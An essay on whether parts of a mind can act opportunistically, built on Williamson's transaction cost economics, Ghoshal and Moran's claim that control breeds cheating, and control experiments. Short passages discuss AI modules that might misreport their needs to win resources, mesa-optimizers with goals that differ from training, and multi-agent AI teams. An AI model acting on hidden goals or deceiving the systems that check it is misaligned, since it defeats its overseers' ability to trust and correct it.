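# Whether internal subprocesses of a mind can be opportunistic

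## What opportunism means, and why it is asked of the parts of a mind

In economics, opportunism means pursuing one's own interest with guile, for example by lying, cheating, withholding information, or keeping to the letter of an agreement while breaking its spirit. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993) that most of the hierarchy in economic life would vanish if nobody behaved this way. A person or an AI system remembers and plans using subprocesses, which are parts of the mind that do distinguishable jobs. A subprocess may be a module, a circuit or a learned rule. A firm audits its purchasing department because the department may cheat, and the question here is whether a mind has a comparable reason to audit its memory or its planner.

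Firms certainly have opportunists. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 frauds by people against the organisations they worked for. In 118 of them, the main culprit worked in purchasing, and the median loss was $120,000. Corruption, which includes bribes, invoice kickbacks and bid rigging, turned up in 83% of the purchasing cases, the highest share among the eight departments with the most fraud (top executives came next, at 66%). These are frauds that investigators caught, so they don't show how many buyers cheat. But the pattern fits the job, because a buyer picks the supplier, colleagues may never see the losing quotes, and the supplier has money to offer.

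### Coase's question and Williamson's answer

Economists between the wars often described the economy as a system that runs itself. If some kind of labour earns more in one use than in another, workers move to the better-paid use without being ordered to. Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that inside a company, a workman changes departments because someone tells him to. He asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production.

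Coase answered that using prices has costs. People have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long contract avoids some of these costs, but the buyer can't foresee exactly what he will want in three years. Employment avoids this problem because the worker agrees, for pay, to follow directions within certain limits, and the employer fills in the details later. These costs would exist even if everyone were honest.

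Williamson took up the same question but allowed for dishonesty. He began from bounded rationality, which means that people intend to act sensibly but have limited knowledge, foresight and computing power. He argued in *Transaction cost economics* that every complex contract is therefore incomplete, meaning that it does not say what to do in every case that may arise. Honest parties could manage the gaps by promising to be candid and cooperative about whatever the contract left open, but the gaps become hazardous when some people will break that promise once enough is at stake. Then it can be worthwhile to bring the transaction inside a firm and put one authority over both sides. *Economic governance* (2009), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement of Williamson's Nobel prize, notes that markets tend to produce haggling, while the authority that ends the haggling is open to abuse.

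A hierarchy, then, is an arrangement in which some parts have authority to direct others and settle disputes between them. Lecture slides from UC San Diego apply this idea to businesses, armies and the brain, where subordinates send information up and carry out commands from above. The slides also give a reason for having a hierarchy, which is that subordinates left to themselves may make conflicting choices. This reason differs from Williamson's because choices can conflict without anyone cheating.

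Williamson mentioned brains only in passing. He described W. Ross Ashby's book *Design for a Brain* as resting on bounded rationality alone, and grouped it with team theory, the mathematics of groups whose members share a common objective. On that classification, the parts of a brain have plenty of trouble coordinating but do not cheat. Williamson gave no argument for this, and didn't need one, because his subject was firms. Still, if he was right about firms, a mind whose parts cannot cheat should need very little of the control that firms need.

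### Four questions to put to a part

*Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* (Klein, 2006) explains how Williamson distinguishes opportunism from plain self-interest. A merely self-interested trader drives a hard bargain but tells the truth when asked and keeps his promises. An opportunist also makes what Williamson called "calculated efforts to mislead, distort, disguise, obfuscate, or otherwise confuse".

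Klein thinks economists can now drop the distinction, because they already treat lying as one more way of serving oneself. Joe Mahoney replied that opportunists play outside the rules of the game, so guarding against them takes far more safeguards than self-interest alone would require. Klein may well be right about firms, but the distinction seems worth keeping for minds, because a mind could easily contain parts with conflicting aims without containing any part that sends false reports. The remedies also differ, since open rivalry calls for some way of settling disputes, while false reports call for an audit.

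Williamson's definition yields four things to ask of any subprocess:

1. Does it have an objective that differs from the whole's?
2. Does it have discretion that the rest cannot check?
3. Does it gain by using that discretion at the whole's expense?
4. Does it misrepresent what it does?

A company buyer who takes kickbacks meets every condition for opportunism. He wants money for himself, only he knows which quotes came in, he keeps the bribe while the firm overpays, and he falsely reports that the best bid won.

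The questions are harder to answer about a part of a mind because it may have no desires at all. We can look instead for an independent interest, meaning an outcome that the part promotes, or that makes the part persist or spread, even when it harms the whole mind. Gain then means more of that outcome, such as a larger share of the brain's energy or more influence over the next decision.

Discretion is easier to find, since in any complicated system most parts receive only the results of each other's work. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Carrillo, Brocas and Alonso) builds a model on this fact. A coordinator divides limited resources among several brain systems, and only the system itself has information about how much its task requires. A system that overstated its requirement could get more than its share. This possibility follows from the model's assumptions, though, and showing that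 a real brain region overstates its requirement would take quite different evidence.

A signal misrepresents something only if it falls short of a standard of honesty. Wathne and Heide (2000), in *Opportunism in Interfirm Relationships*, argue that exploiting a partner who cannot leave is opportunism only if it violates a norm of that relationship. Similarly, a signal inside a mind can presumably be false only if the rest of the system ordinarily relies on it to stand for something, as a pang of hunger stands for a shortage of food. Williamson's word "calculated" suggests that the sender must also intend to mislead. If he meant it strictly, a part that intends nothing can never be opportunistic, however much damage its signals do.

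### Error, conflict and opportunism

Someone who moved house last month leaves work tired and drives to the old address. Memory supplied the old route, nothing checked it in time, and the driver lost half an hour. This was an error, and no part of the driver gained from it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the general point that an agent acting for a principal can do what the principal does not want, even when their incentives are identical, because the two have different information. A bad result is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a rival goal.

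Conflict is another matter. Michael Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) gives the example of locking the refrigerator at night and putting the keys where your midnight self will be too lazy to look. At midnight the same person will trade long-term health for a full stomach. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) describes a well-known model of this kind, by Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin, in which each individual is both a farsighted planner and a shortsighted doer. The objectives differ, and the doer can win at the planner's expense. But there is no deceit in it. The person who locks the door in the evening knows perfectly well what midnight will bring, which is why the lock helps. (If the hunger came with a false memory of having skipped dinner, the case would start to look different.)

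Wathne and Heide illustrate opportunism proper by retelling a story from the car industry. Ford wanted one supplier to design and make all the seats for its 1996 Taurus, and chose Lear. Lear was badly short of engineers and, by their account, committed itself to a contract it knew it could not fulfil. According to Ford, it then missed deadlines and failed to meet its targets for weight and price. This would not have been opportunism if Lear had honestly overrated its engineers, which would have been an error, or openly refused to work below a certain price, which would have been conflict. Wathne and Heide also exclude misunderstandings and honest disagreements.

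| Case | Different objective? | Unchecked discretion? | Gain at the whole's expense? | Misrepresentation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to the old address | No | Yes | No | No |
| Eating at midnight | Yes | Yes, until someone locks the door | Yes | No |
| Lear's promise to Ford (the "whole" is their joint project) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An inspector who saw only the late seats could not have told which of these had happened. The same difficulty is worse with a mind, because no one can question a brain region such as the hippocampus about what it did.

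### Three kinds of mind and five positions

The evidence concerns human brains, programs deliberately built from competing modules, and trained neural networks. Findings about one do not automatically apply to the others.

Economists have been asking a version of the question about brains since at least Shefrin and Thaler (1977), who proposed "modeling man as an organization" in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* and borrowed the theory of employers and their agents. Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, divide the brain into two systems with three sources of conflict: one system has information the other lacks, their time horizons differ, and tempting rewards exert an extra pull. From the first two conflicts they derive a rule by which the uninformed system ties consumption to labour in every period, much as an employer who cannot verify an employee's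 reasons might insist on results. From the unequal information and the pull of temptation they derive a cap on consumption. People do set themselves rules like these. But the models assume private information and clashing aims from the start, with some support from neuroscience, so their success in explaining self-discipline does not show that one brain system deceives another.

In a program built from modules, the designer decides what each module is rewarded for, so an independent interest is much easier to identify. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, proposes an AI system of five modules (for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation) that compete for computing resources according to their performance. Chai asks Coase's question of why every parameter should not compete with every other, and gives Coase's answer that running the competition uses resources,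 in this case computation, so past some point the overhead would outweigh the useful work. Chai worries that a module might benefit more from cheating than from complying, and would arrange incentives so that good behaviour benefits it most, though Chai doubts that it means anything for a computational unit to "want" to be aligned. The proposal is conceptual, but it shows that one can worry about cheating modules without assuming they have desires.

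A trained neural network, the kind of system behind current language models, has no such accounts. Training adjusts its numerical weights together to improve one overall score, the base objective, and doesn't reward any part separately. No one defines the boundaries between its parts beforehand, so researchers have to look for them afterwards. This makes a neural network the hardest case in which to say what an independent interest would be.

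*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the economists' framework to teams of AI agents, in which a supervisor delegates to sub-agents that have private information and diverging goals. These teams are limited evidence about the parts of a mind, because each member is a complete model, which makes the team more like a firm. Much of what goes wrong in these teams is also not cheating. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found that when some agents noticed an ethical problem, their warning often failed to spread to the others. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts the opportunism of classic economic theory with the immediate overhead in such groups, which often comes from passing on, compressing and checking context.

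Researchers disagree about why control exists and whether the parts of a mind have interests of their own. Williamson argues that control exists because some people are opportunistic, which implies that parts unable to cheat would need little of it. The management scholars Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran reply that control itself produces opportunism, by teaching those under it to behave as badly as their supervisors expect. Others hold that hierarchies exist mainly to coordinate, so even perfectly loyal parts with limited knowledge would need direction. Others think the parts of a mind have no interests of their own, and that a cheating memory is a figure of speech. Against this, some AI alignment researchers argue that training can produce a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, and that this goal may differ from the one that training rewarded.

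## Williamson's case that control exists because people are opportunistic

Most trades don't need anyone in charge. A factory that wants ordinary bolts buys them from the cheapest seller, and if that seller lets it down, it goes elsewhere next month. Williamson wanted to explain why some trades don't stay this way, and a company ends up owning its supplier and giving it orders. His explanation requires three conditions to hold at once: the contract has gaps, the parties can't easily leave each other, and at least one of them might take advantage of that.

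### How an ordinary trade becomes hazardous

Contracts have gaps because of bounded rationality, and the gaps matter because circumstances change. Masten (2021), in *Adaptation, adjudication, and private ordering*, treats adaptation to change as the central problem in Williamson's work. If nothing changed after the parties signed, almost any arrangement would do. When something does change, a court could in principle decide what the contract should have said, but the judge would need to know the details of the business and redo the parties' calculations. Courts are rarely equipped for this, so most parties negotiate instead, and a lawsuit is often part of the negotiation.

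Specialised investment stops them from leaving. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, called this asset specificity, meaning that an asset loses much of its value if it is put to another use. Ten firms may bid for a contract, but once the winner has built the equipment and its staff have learned the customer's habits, the other nine can no longer compete on equal terms, and the customer and supplier depend on each other.

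One of Williamson's examples is a mining town forty miles from the nearest city. A miner who builds a house there depends on one employer to make the investment worthwhile, so he will want higher wages or a promise that the company will buy the house back if it lays him off. Mobile homes later removed much of this difficulty because miners could take their houses with them, even though people were no more honest than before.

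Opportunism makes the gaps and the lock-in dangerous. A buyer might say that demand has collapsed and ask for a lower price, and the supplier often can't check whether it has.

Williamson argued that the parties need what he called governance only when all three conditions hold. Governance is an arrangement for adapting the deal and settling disputes after they have signed, and it may go as far as putting both sides under one owner. If people had unlimited foresight, they could settle everything at the start. If other customers could use the supplier's equipment, competition would protect both sides. If nobody were opportunistic, the parties could promise to deal with surprises fairly. Williamson called these the worlds of planning, competition and promise.

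### Price, hazard and safeguard

Williamson condensed the argument into a scheme with three outcomes, labelled nodes A, B and C. Each has a price *p*, a hazard *k* from specialised investment, and a safeguard *s*. He assumed that competition makes each supplier charge just enough to break even on average. The numbers below are invented.

A carmaker wants 100,000 brackets. Any machine shop can make them on general-purpose equipment for $10 each, and if the carmaker cancels, the shop can make something else. Neither company needs protection from the other in this case, which Williamson calls node A.

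A supplier could instead build a machine that makes only this bracket. The machine costs $300,000, wears out after one order and is worthless to anyone else, but it cuts the running cost to $5 a bracket. Spread over the order, the machine's price adds $3 to the cost of each bracket, so a supplier who was sure of being paid would break even at $8.

Once the machine exists, however, the carmaker can claim that its sales have collapsed and that it will take the brackets at $6 or not at all. The supplier can't check the sales figures. Since $6 still covers the running cost, the supplier gives in and loses $200,000 on the order. Suppose that one carmaker in five would do this, and that the supplier can't tell which. The supplier then needs a price that breaks even across all five:

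0.8*p* + 0.2 × $6 = $8, so *p* = $8.50

This is node B, where there is a hazard and no safeguard. Each of the four honest carmakers pays $50,000 more than it would if all five were honest, and these extra payments add up to exactly what the fifth takes.

An honest carmaker therefore has a reason to limit its own options. It can agree to pay the supplier $300,000 if it walks away, and to let an arbitrator inspect its books if it claims hardship. The threat now fails, because the supplier would rather take the $300,000 than sell at $6. This arrangement is node C, and if the arbitrator costs 20 cents a bracket, the price comes to $8.20.

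| Case | Machine | Safeguard | Price per bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node A | General-purpose | None needed | $10.00 |
| Node B | Special-purpose | None | $8.50 |
| Node C | Special-purpose | Termination payment and arbitrator | $8.20 |
| Every carmaker keeps its word | Special-purpose | None needed | $8.00 |

If half of all carmakers cheated, the node B price would rise to $10 and the special machine would lose its advantage. Williamson expected deals at node B to be unstable for this kind of reason. The parties either go back to the general-purpose machine or add a safeguard.

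None of this requires one side to command the other. Hierarchy becomes useful when the parties deal with each other constantly and the bracket keeps changing, because each change reopens the contract and gives somebody another chance to haggle. The carmaker may then do better to buy the supplier, so that a manager can order the change and settle any quarrel. But common ownership has its own costs. In Hodgson and Gindis (2007), *An Interview with Oliver Williamson*, Williamson called the firm the organisational form of last resort, because its bureaucratic costs probably grow as it ages.

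### The general clause

The last row of the table is the world of promise, where honest parties promise to be candid and cooperative. Williamson called this promise the general clause. In the 1985 wording, the parties also promise to maximize their joint profit and to divide the gains by a ratio fixed in advance.

Suppose the carmaker and its supplier sign such a clause and both mean it. When the price of steel jumps, the supplier reports its true costs and the carmaker reports what a delay would cost. They pick the response that leaves the most to share, and they share it. The contract still has as many gaps as before, but they no longer put anyone at risk, so the supplier can build the machine without a termination payment or an arbitrator.

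Anyone can sign a general clause, including the carmaker who plans to plead hardship, so the clause works only if the promise is self-enforcing, meaning that people keep it without anybody making them. Williamson therefore expected that without opportunism, most hierarchy and most complex contracting would vanish, because if all such promises were self-enforcing, there would be no reason to replace trade between independent parties with orders from a common owner.

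The economist Richard Langlois objected that the problem could just as well be blamed on bounded rationality, since parties with unlimited knowledge and foresight could write a complete contract that left opportunists nothing to exploit. Williamson accepted that premise but denied that it made opportunism irrelevant, because removing opportunism would also remove the problem. That seems right, but it makes "control exists because people are opportunistic" shorthand. On his account, control exists because people who can't foresee everything have to deal with others who may exploit this, in trades that they can't easily leave.

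Honest people would still make mistakes. The carmaker and the supplier might both overestimate demand in good faith, and the machine would stand idle. In a footnote to the 1985 book, Williamson conceded that an economy of honest but limited people would miss opportunities and discover some errors too late. But he held that replacing contracts with common ownership would not fix these failures, presumably because the same people would make the same forecasts in one firm.

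This is one of the weaker points in the case, because a common owner may bring together facts that two separate firms would never have thought to compare. *Moving Opportunism to the Back Seat*, a later critique from management research, argues that Williamson's theory takes a simplistic view of hierarchy because it leaves out the transaction costs that bounded rationality creates. The paper allows one exception, Williamson's observation that splitting a large company into divisions relieves managers overloaded with communication. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson goes further and argues that firms would need hierarchy even if everyone in them were honest.

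### Why a minority is enough

Williamson's argument requires only that some people are opportunistic some of the time, and that others can rarely tell in advance who they are. In his Nobel lecture, he added that most people do what they say most of the time, and some do more, without working out whether they will gain from it.

In the bracket example, too, four carmakers in five are honest, but the supplier has to charge all of them $8.50 because it can't tell them from the fifth. Williamson quoted the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought of sanctions as a guarantee that people who obey willingly will not be sacrificed to those who won't. Williamson was also pessimistic about cooperatives that rely on their members' goodwill, because a few opportunists can join and exploit the rest. To last, a cooperative has to screen newcomers and penalise cheats.

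Williamson argued that opportunism isn't visible everywhere because many people are well socialised and safeguards deter many of the others. Those safeguards make the theory harder to test, because a firm with very little cheating might have honest staff or just good auditors.

### From firms to brains

*Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) had already used bounded rationality and opportunism to explain why individuals form work groups and why work groups combine into larger organisations. Williamson never applied the argument to the parts of one person. He comes closest in his remark about Ashby's *Design for a Brain*, near the start of the 1993 paper, where he concedes that bounded rationality is the main concern for many problems of organisation. His other examples include team theory and Herbert Simon's 1962 paper on the architecture of complexity. He then says that economists who ignore opportunism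 will miss or misread a huge number of other problems, and returns to firms.

Simon's paper is a slightly awkward example for Williamson, who thought hierarchy would mostly vanish without opportunism, because the paper is about hierarchy. But Simon used the word loosely, for any system whose subsystems have subsystems of their own, as organs consist of tissues and tissues of cells. Williamson expected authority to disappear, and nothing in his argument suggests that this kind of nesting would disappear too.

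A brain seems to meet two of his three conditions in an extreme form. Each part has limited information, and the parts are about as specialised and locked in as anything could be. A hippocampus can't offer its services to another brain, and a brain that is dissatisfied with its hippocampus can't hire a new one. If the scheme applies to brains at all, then opportunism alone decides whether a brain belongs to the world of promise or the world of governance. The argument that it belongs to the world of promise has four steps, and only the first two are Williamson's own:

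1. Without opportunism, most complex contracting and hierarchy would vanish. This is his claim, and he made it about economic actors.
2. Ashby's account of the brain relies on bounded rationality alone. This is also his claim, and it is about a book.
3. The parts of a brain are not opportunistic. This is an inference, and a weak one, because a theory can leave out something that exists. Williamson's complaint about his fellow economists was that they had done exactly this with firms.
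4. A brain therefore needs little authority over its parts. This is a further inference from steps 1 and 3.

Even if step 3 is true, step 4 needs more than an absence of deceit. The general clause requires both candour and cooperation, and a part could supply one without the other. The midnight self that empties the refrigerator hides nothing, but the refrigerator still needs a lock because that self, unlike Williamson's merely self-interested traders, doesn't keep agreements. On Williamson's argument, a mind can do without control only if its parts keep useful arrangements even when they would gain by breaking them, or if they never gain by breaking them.

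The second possibility may describe many parts of a mind. Williamson called the category below simple self-interest "obedience". Obedient agents have no interests apart from the goals that someone sets for them. He thought this was an unrealistic assumption about people, but noted that robots satisfy it without having to be socialised, though only within a limited range of responses. An obedient part of a mind has nothing to gain by breaking an arrangement, so it doesn't need policing.

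A part of a mind that isn't opportunistic may still need instructions. The carmaker and the supplier in the world of promise understand their businesses, and each can recognise a joint gain when the other points it out. But a brain region that handles edges and colours presumably has no information about what would be best for the whole person, and a sincere commitment to cooperate wouldn't supply it. Williamson's footnote on honest economies leaves some room for this, since he says people in them would still hand decisions to whoever had the better information or judgement. Some would still direct and others follow, but without audits, penalties or haggling.

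There is another reason for caution, which comes from Williamson's account of why firms don't grow without limit. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson asked why one giant firm can't do everything that many small firms do, and a little more. It could buy a supplier, let it run exactly as before, and step in only when stepping in would help. For this to work, the parties have to keep four promises:

- The new owner lets the supplier keep its earnings.
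- The supplier takes proper care of equipment that it no longer owns.
- The owner intervenes only when there is a net gain.
- The owner reports the gain honestly and shares it as agreed.

None of these promises is self-enforcing. For instance, the owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to its own side. A larger firm is therefore not always better than smaller ones.

But if no one is opportunistic, all four promises hold, and by Williamson's reasoning the combined firm never does worse than the separate ones and sometimes does better. Honesty therefore removes both the main need for hierarchy and the main objection to it. He didn't apply this to minds, but it seems to follow that a mind made of loyal parts could have a good deal of central direction simply because direction would have few drawbacks. A chain of command in the brain would then be poor evidence that any part needs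 restraining.

The point about minorities also applies to minds. A mind might need safeguards even if most of its parts are loyal, since one part that overstated its needs could do considerable damage if the rest couldn't tell which one it was. But while a supplier can't look inside a carmaker, the designer of a modular program can often inspect a module before relying on it, and to that extent the problem of an unidentified minority is milder.

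### What the empirical tests measure

Williamson reported in 2009 that economists had run more than 800 empirical tests of his predictions about firms by 2006, and he cited a review by Jeffrey Macher and Barak Richman (2008) that found the results broadly corroborative. He also quoted Geyskens, Steenkamp and Kumar (2006), who found that the theory stood on "a remarkably broad empirical foundation". Williamson chose which reviews of his own theory to quote, but 800 tests is a lot for the field.

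The theory's basic prediction is that firms will tend to make a thing themselves rather than buy it when assets are specialised and serious disturbances are likely. To test this, a researcher needs to know how specialised the assets are, how uncertain the business is, and whether the firm makes or buys, but not whether anybody lied. Opportunism is part of the explanation for the expected pattern, but in a standard test of this kind researchers assume it rather than measure it.

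That leaves room for other explanations. Suppose specialised brackets are harder to describe to an outsider, so honest firms keep misunderstanding each other until one buys the other. The data would show the same link between specialised assets and common ownership. Hundreds of studies confirming the link would do little to show whether opportunism or misunderstanding explains it, and that difference is what matters for a mind whose parts may have trouble communicating but no wish to cheat.

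Some of the research on contract terms bears more directly on opportunism. Williamson argued that a request to change the price should arouse more suspicion than a request to change the quantity. A price cut transfers money directly to the side asking for it, which gives that side an obvious motive to invent a reason, while a buyer who asks for fewer brackets probably needs fewer. Masten reports that contracts often let one party vary the quantity on its own, but very rarely let one party set the price. This is what one would expect if the parties worry about manipulation, and it is harder to explain by honest misunderstanding. It shows that the parties guard against opportunism, but it doesn't show how much opportunism there would be if they didn't.

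A 1998 study by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger tested Williamson's theory, transaction cost economics, against rival theories using firms' decisions to make or buy information services. Only some of the findings supported his theory. When Hodgson and Gindis raised the study in a 2006 interview, Williamson answered that the main rival, which explains firms by what they are good at, still had no testable central hypothesis.

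The interviewers also pointed out that carmakers now buy many parts that require highly specialised investment, which seems to contradict Williamson's prediction. He replied that his predictions assume other things are equal, that Japanese institutions supported outsourcing, and that Detroit had brought too much in-house. He added that Toyota renewed the contracts of suppliers who performed well and penalised those who didn't. These points are reasonable, and Toyota's treatment of suppliers fits node C fairly well. But the theory is harder to prove wrong if it can explain both making and buying by appealing to circumstances.

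A more direct test would measure how often people cheat under different degrees of control when assets are equally specialised. The results would still need careful interpretation. If control breeds opportunism, as Ghoshal and Moran charge, frequent cheating in a closely supervised firm could be either the reason for the supervision or a result of it.

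## Ghoshal and Moran's case that control produces opportunism

Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran argued in *Bad for Practice* (1996) that close supervision can cause the cheating it is supposed to prevent. They accepted that people in firms sometimes cheat. Williamson took it as given that some people will cheat when enough is at stake, but Ghoshal and Moran thought that how many people cheat depends partly on how a firm treats its staff. A manager who organises everything around the expectation of cheating may therefore get more of it.

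Ghoshal and Moran opened with a joke told among business people. Two hikers wake to find a tiger near their tent, and one of them reaches for his running shoes. When his friend says that nobody can outrun a tiger, he replies that he only has to outrun his friend. Ghoshal and Moran saw Williamson's view of people in this hiker, who abandons his friend first because he can't be sure of his friend's loyalty. It doesn't occur to him that the two of them could climb a tree or light a fire. Even if he survives this tiger, he will sooner or later meet a faster partner or have nobody left to hike with.

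*The hikers & the tiger*, an online classroom exercise, pairs this story with Williamson's reply from *Economic Organization: The Case for Candor* (1996). Williamson argued that a sensible hiker thinks about tigers before leaving home, so he brings a weapon and looks for companions with a good reputation. If only people with a bad reputation are available, he picks a safer route or stays at home. Only hikers who failed to plan ahead have to rely on each other's altruism when the tiger arrives.

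This is a fair answer to the joke, in which nobody has taken any precautions. But it doesn't address the paper's main complaint, which is about how precautions affect the people they are aimed at. If the careful hiker searches his companion's bag for running shoes every evening, the companion may become much less willing to stand and fight.

### Attitude and behaviour

Ghoshal and Moran distinguished opportunism, which they treated as an attitude, from opportunistic behaviour. A clerk who is willing to pad his expenses, but doesn't because he knows an auditor reads every receipt, has the attitude without the behaviour. In their account, the attitude depends partly on what people bring from earlier life and partly on how people feel about the organisation, which Ghoshal and Moran called "feelings for the entity".

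Control deters cheating directly by making it riskier. But surveillance and sanctions also make people like the organisation less, which strengthens their opportunistic attitude and leads to more cheating wherever the control doesn't reach. The theory predicts that control will increase cheating overall only when the second effect is larger than the first.

An invented example shows when that happens. A firm makes 100 purchases a month, and its buyers cheat on 10 of them if there are no checks. Buyers never cheat on a purchase that an auditor is going to check, but every 10 checks annoy them enough to raise the rate of cheating on unchecked purchases by 3 percentage points.

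| Purchases checked | Rate of cheating on the rest | Total cheated purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 30 | 19% | 13.3 |
| 50 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 90 | 37% | 3.7 |

In this example, light checking raises the total, while heavy checking lowers it. If every 10 checks raised the rate by less than 1 point, any amount of checking would lower the total. So control increases opportunism only if people resent it strongly and it leaves gaps in which they can act on that resentment.

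### How the theory could make itself true

The effect becomes a loop when managers learn the wrong lesson from what they see:

1. A manager believes that some of her staff will cheat and can't tell which ones, so she introduces checks on everybody.
2. The honest majority take the checks as a sign that she distrusts them, and they care less about the firm.
3. Some of them start doing only what the checks measure, and a few begin to cheat where there are no checks.
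4. The manager discovers some of this and concludes that she was right about people. When staff behave well, she gives the credit to the checks.
5. She adds more checks, and the staff react as they did in step 2.

Williamson's argument that a few opportunists are enough to justify safeguards makes step 2 more likely, because the checks fall mostly on people who would have behaved well anyway. Step 4 also has some experimental support. In 1958 the psychologist Lloyd Strickland had people supervise two workers and made them watch one much more often than the other. The workers produced the same amount, but afterwards the supervisors trusted the closely watched one less.

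The loop doesn't have to run forever. If the manager in the example above keeps adding checks, they eventually cover so many purchases that cheating falls. Her department would then behave well but dislike her, and the fall in cheating would seem to support Williamson.

Foss and Klein (2005), in *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics*, object that Ghoshal and Moran question the large empirical literature behind Williamson's theory while offering little systematic evidence for their own. Ghoshal and Moran suggested that firms might own specialised assets because these make it cheaper to organise work inside a firm, regardless of the hazards of using the market. They could cite a 1991 study by Scott Masten, James Meehan and Edward Snyder, which showed that this is possible for specialised human skills. Foss and Klein reply that no one has shown it for machines, and that Ghoshal and Moran don't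 explain why it would be true of them. Their reply seems right. A team with unusual shared skills may be easier to manage from within, but it is hard to see why owning a specialised machine would improve anyone's feelings about the company.

The objection is weaker against the loop itself, because the tests of Williamson's theory mostly don't measure opportunism and so can't show whether control increases it. Moran and Ghoshal answered Williamson in the same volume of the journal with *Theories of economic organization: The case for realism and balance* (1996). In *Let's Give Opportunism the Proper Back Seat*, Lumineau and Verbeke (2016) wrote that scholars had credibly criticised Williamson's assumption of opportunism for decades but had made little progress in providing an alternative.

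### The organizational advantage

Ghoshal and Moran also argued that firms can do some things that markets can't do at all, which they called the organizational advantage, whereas Williamson treated the firm as what people turn to when a market fails. A firm can give people a shared purpose, so that they take initiative and help each other before anyone knows what the result will be worth, while a market is good at getting the most out of opportunities that people can already describe and price.

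An engineer might be asked to spend a week helping another team with an idea that will probably fail. No outside customer would pay for that week, because nobody can say what it would produce. If her firm measures every hour against her own targets, she has a good reason to refuse. She is more likely to help if she trusts the firm to remember that she did. On Ghoshal and Moran's view, a firm that relies on close monitoring and precise rewards damages the one thing it does better than a market, which is getting people to do work whose results nobody can specify in advance.

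If Ghoshal and Moran are right, firms would still have a purpose in Williamson's world of promise, although they might use much less supervision.

Foss and Klein are sceptical of arguments like this. In reply to other writers who think firms exist because they are communities that build shared knowledge, they point out that industrial districts of separate businesses build it too. Without opportunism, people could meet under one factory roof, each owning or renting their own equipment, and develop whatever common habits they needed. The same reply works fairly well against the organizational advantage. If trust produces initiative and everyone is trustworthy, it isn't obvious why the engineer and the other team need the same employer.

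Ghoshal and Moran also warned that managers who worry about opportunism would be distracted from building the collective energy of their organisation. But Lazzarini, Islam and Mesquita (2008), in *Self-interest and organizational performance*, surveyed 419 managers in the United States and Brazil and found that those who thought self-interest was common were not necessarily less concerned with treating people fairly. Managers who cared about fairness also made more use of performance evaluation and incentives, and units whose managers emphasised both seemed to do better. This is evidence that one manager can use both approaches. However, the managers judged performance themselves, by comparing results with their own expectations, and the survey didn't ask their subordinates how they felt.

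### When a theory can fulfil itself

In 2005 Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton extended the charge from Williamson to economics in general, which they argued makes people more selfish by teaching them to expect selfishness. The idea goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, who described a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true.

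Felin and Foss (2008), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, answered that objective reality and human nature limit how far theories can fulfil themselves. They accept that theories change behaviour, but think this happens mainly when the theories are more accurate than the alternatives. They point out that economists also assumed for a long time that people are perfectly rational and know everything relevant to their choices. If a theory could fulfil itself simply by being popular, this one should have done so, but people still don't know everything relevant to their choices, even though economics is as influential as ever.

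Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009), in *How and Why Theories Matter*, replied that people can't decide to be omniscient but can decide to be more selfish. They set out the conditions that a theory has to meet before it can fulfil itself:

- The people it describes know about it and are able to act on it.
- Someone changes rules, technology or working practices to fit it.
- Its supporters have the power to make those changes.

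Both sides discuss the Black-Scholes model, a formula for pricing stock options, which are rights to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Felin and Foss say that traders in Chicago adopted the formula because it captured something true about what options are worth. Ferraro and colleagues reply that its predictions at first differed widely from actual prices, and became more accurate once traders had sheets of prices calculated from it, and later software that used it. Its accuracy then fell significantly after the stock market crash of October 1987. The early improvement favours Ferraro and colleagues, since a formula that merely described prices would not become more accurate because traders used it. The later decline suggests that Felin and Foss are right about there being limits to this effect.

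The evidence about selfishness is less clear. Ferraro and colleagues cite findings that business students cheat more than other students. They also cite a Swiss field experiment by Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier, in which business students gave less to a fund for needy students from the start of their studies, so their courses can't have caused that initial difference. Ferraro and colleagues accept that more research is needed to separate the effects of teaching from differences in who chooses the subject.

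Ghoshal and Moran's loop requires less than these conditions suggest, because only the manager has to believe the theory. Her staff need not have heard of Williamson, but they must notice the checks and resent what the checks imply.

### Experiments on the hidden costs of control

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested that reaction in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They anonymously paired a principal, who started with nothing, with an agent, who started with 120 points. The agent decided how many points to give up, and the principal received double that number. Before the agent decided, the principal chose whether to impose a small minimum or leave the agent free. Each agent stated in advance what they would give in each case, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare the same person's responses to control and to freedom.

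A purely selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose the minimum. Falk and Kosfeld ran the game with three different minimums, and the agents gave these averages:

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when free | Average gift when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
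| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

With a minimum of 5, control roughly halved what the principal received. The principal gained from control only with a minimum of 20, when the extra points selfish agents had to give outweighed the points generous agents withheld. This resembles the invented purchasing department, in which a little control is worse than none. Most agents gave less under control, and those who reacted badly tended to say they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

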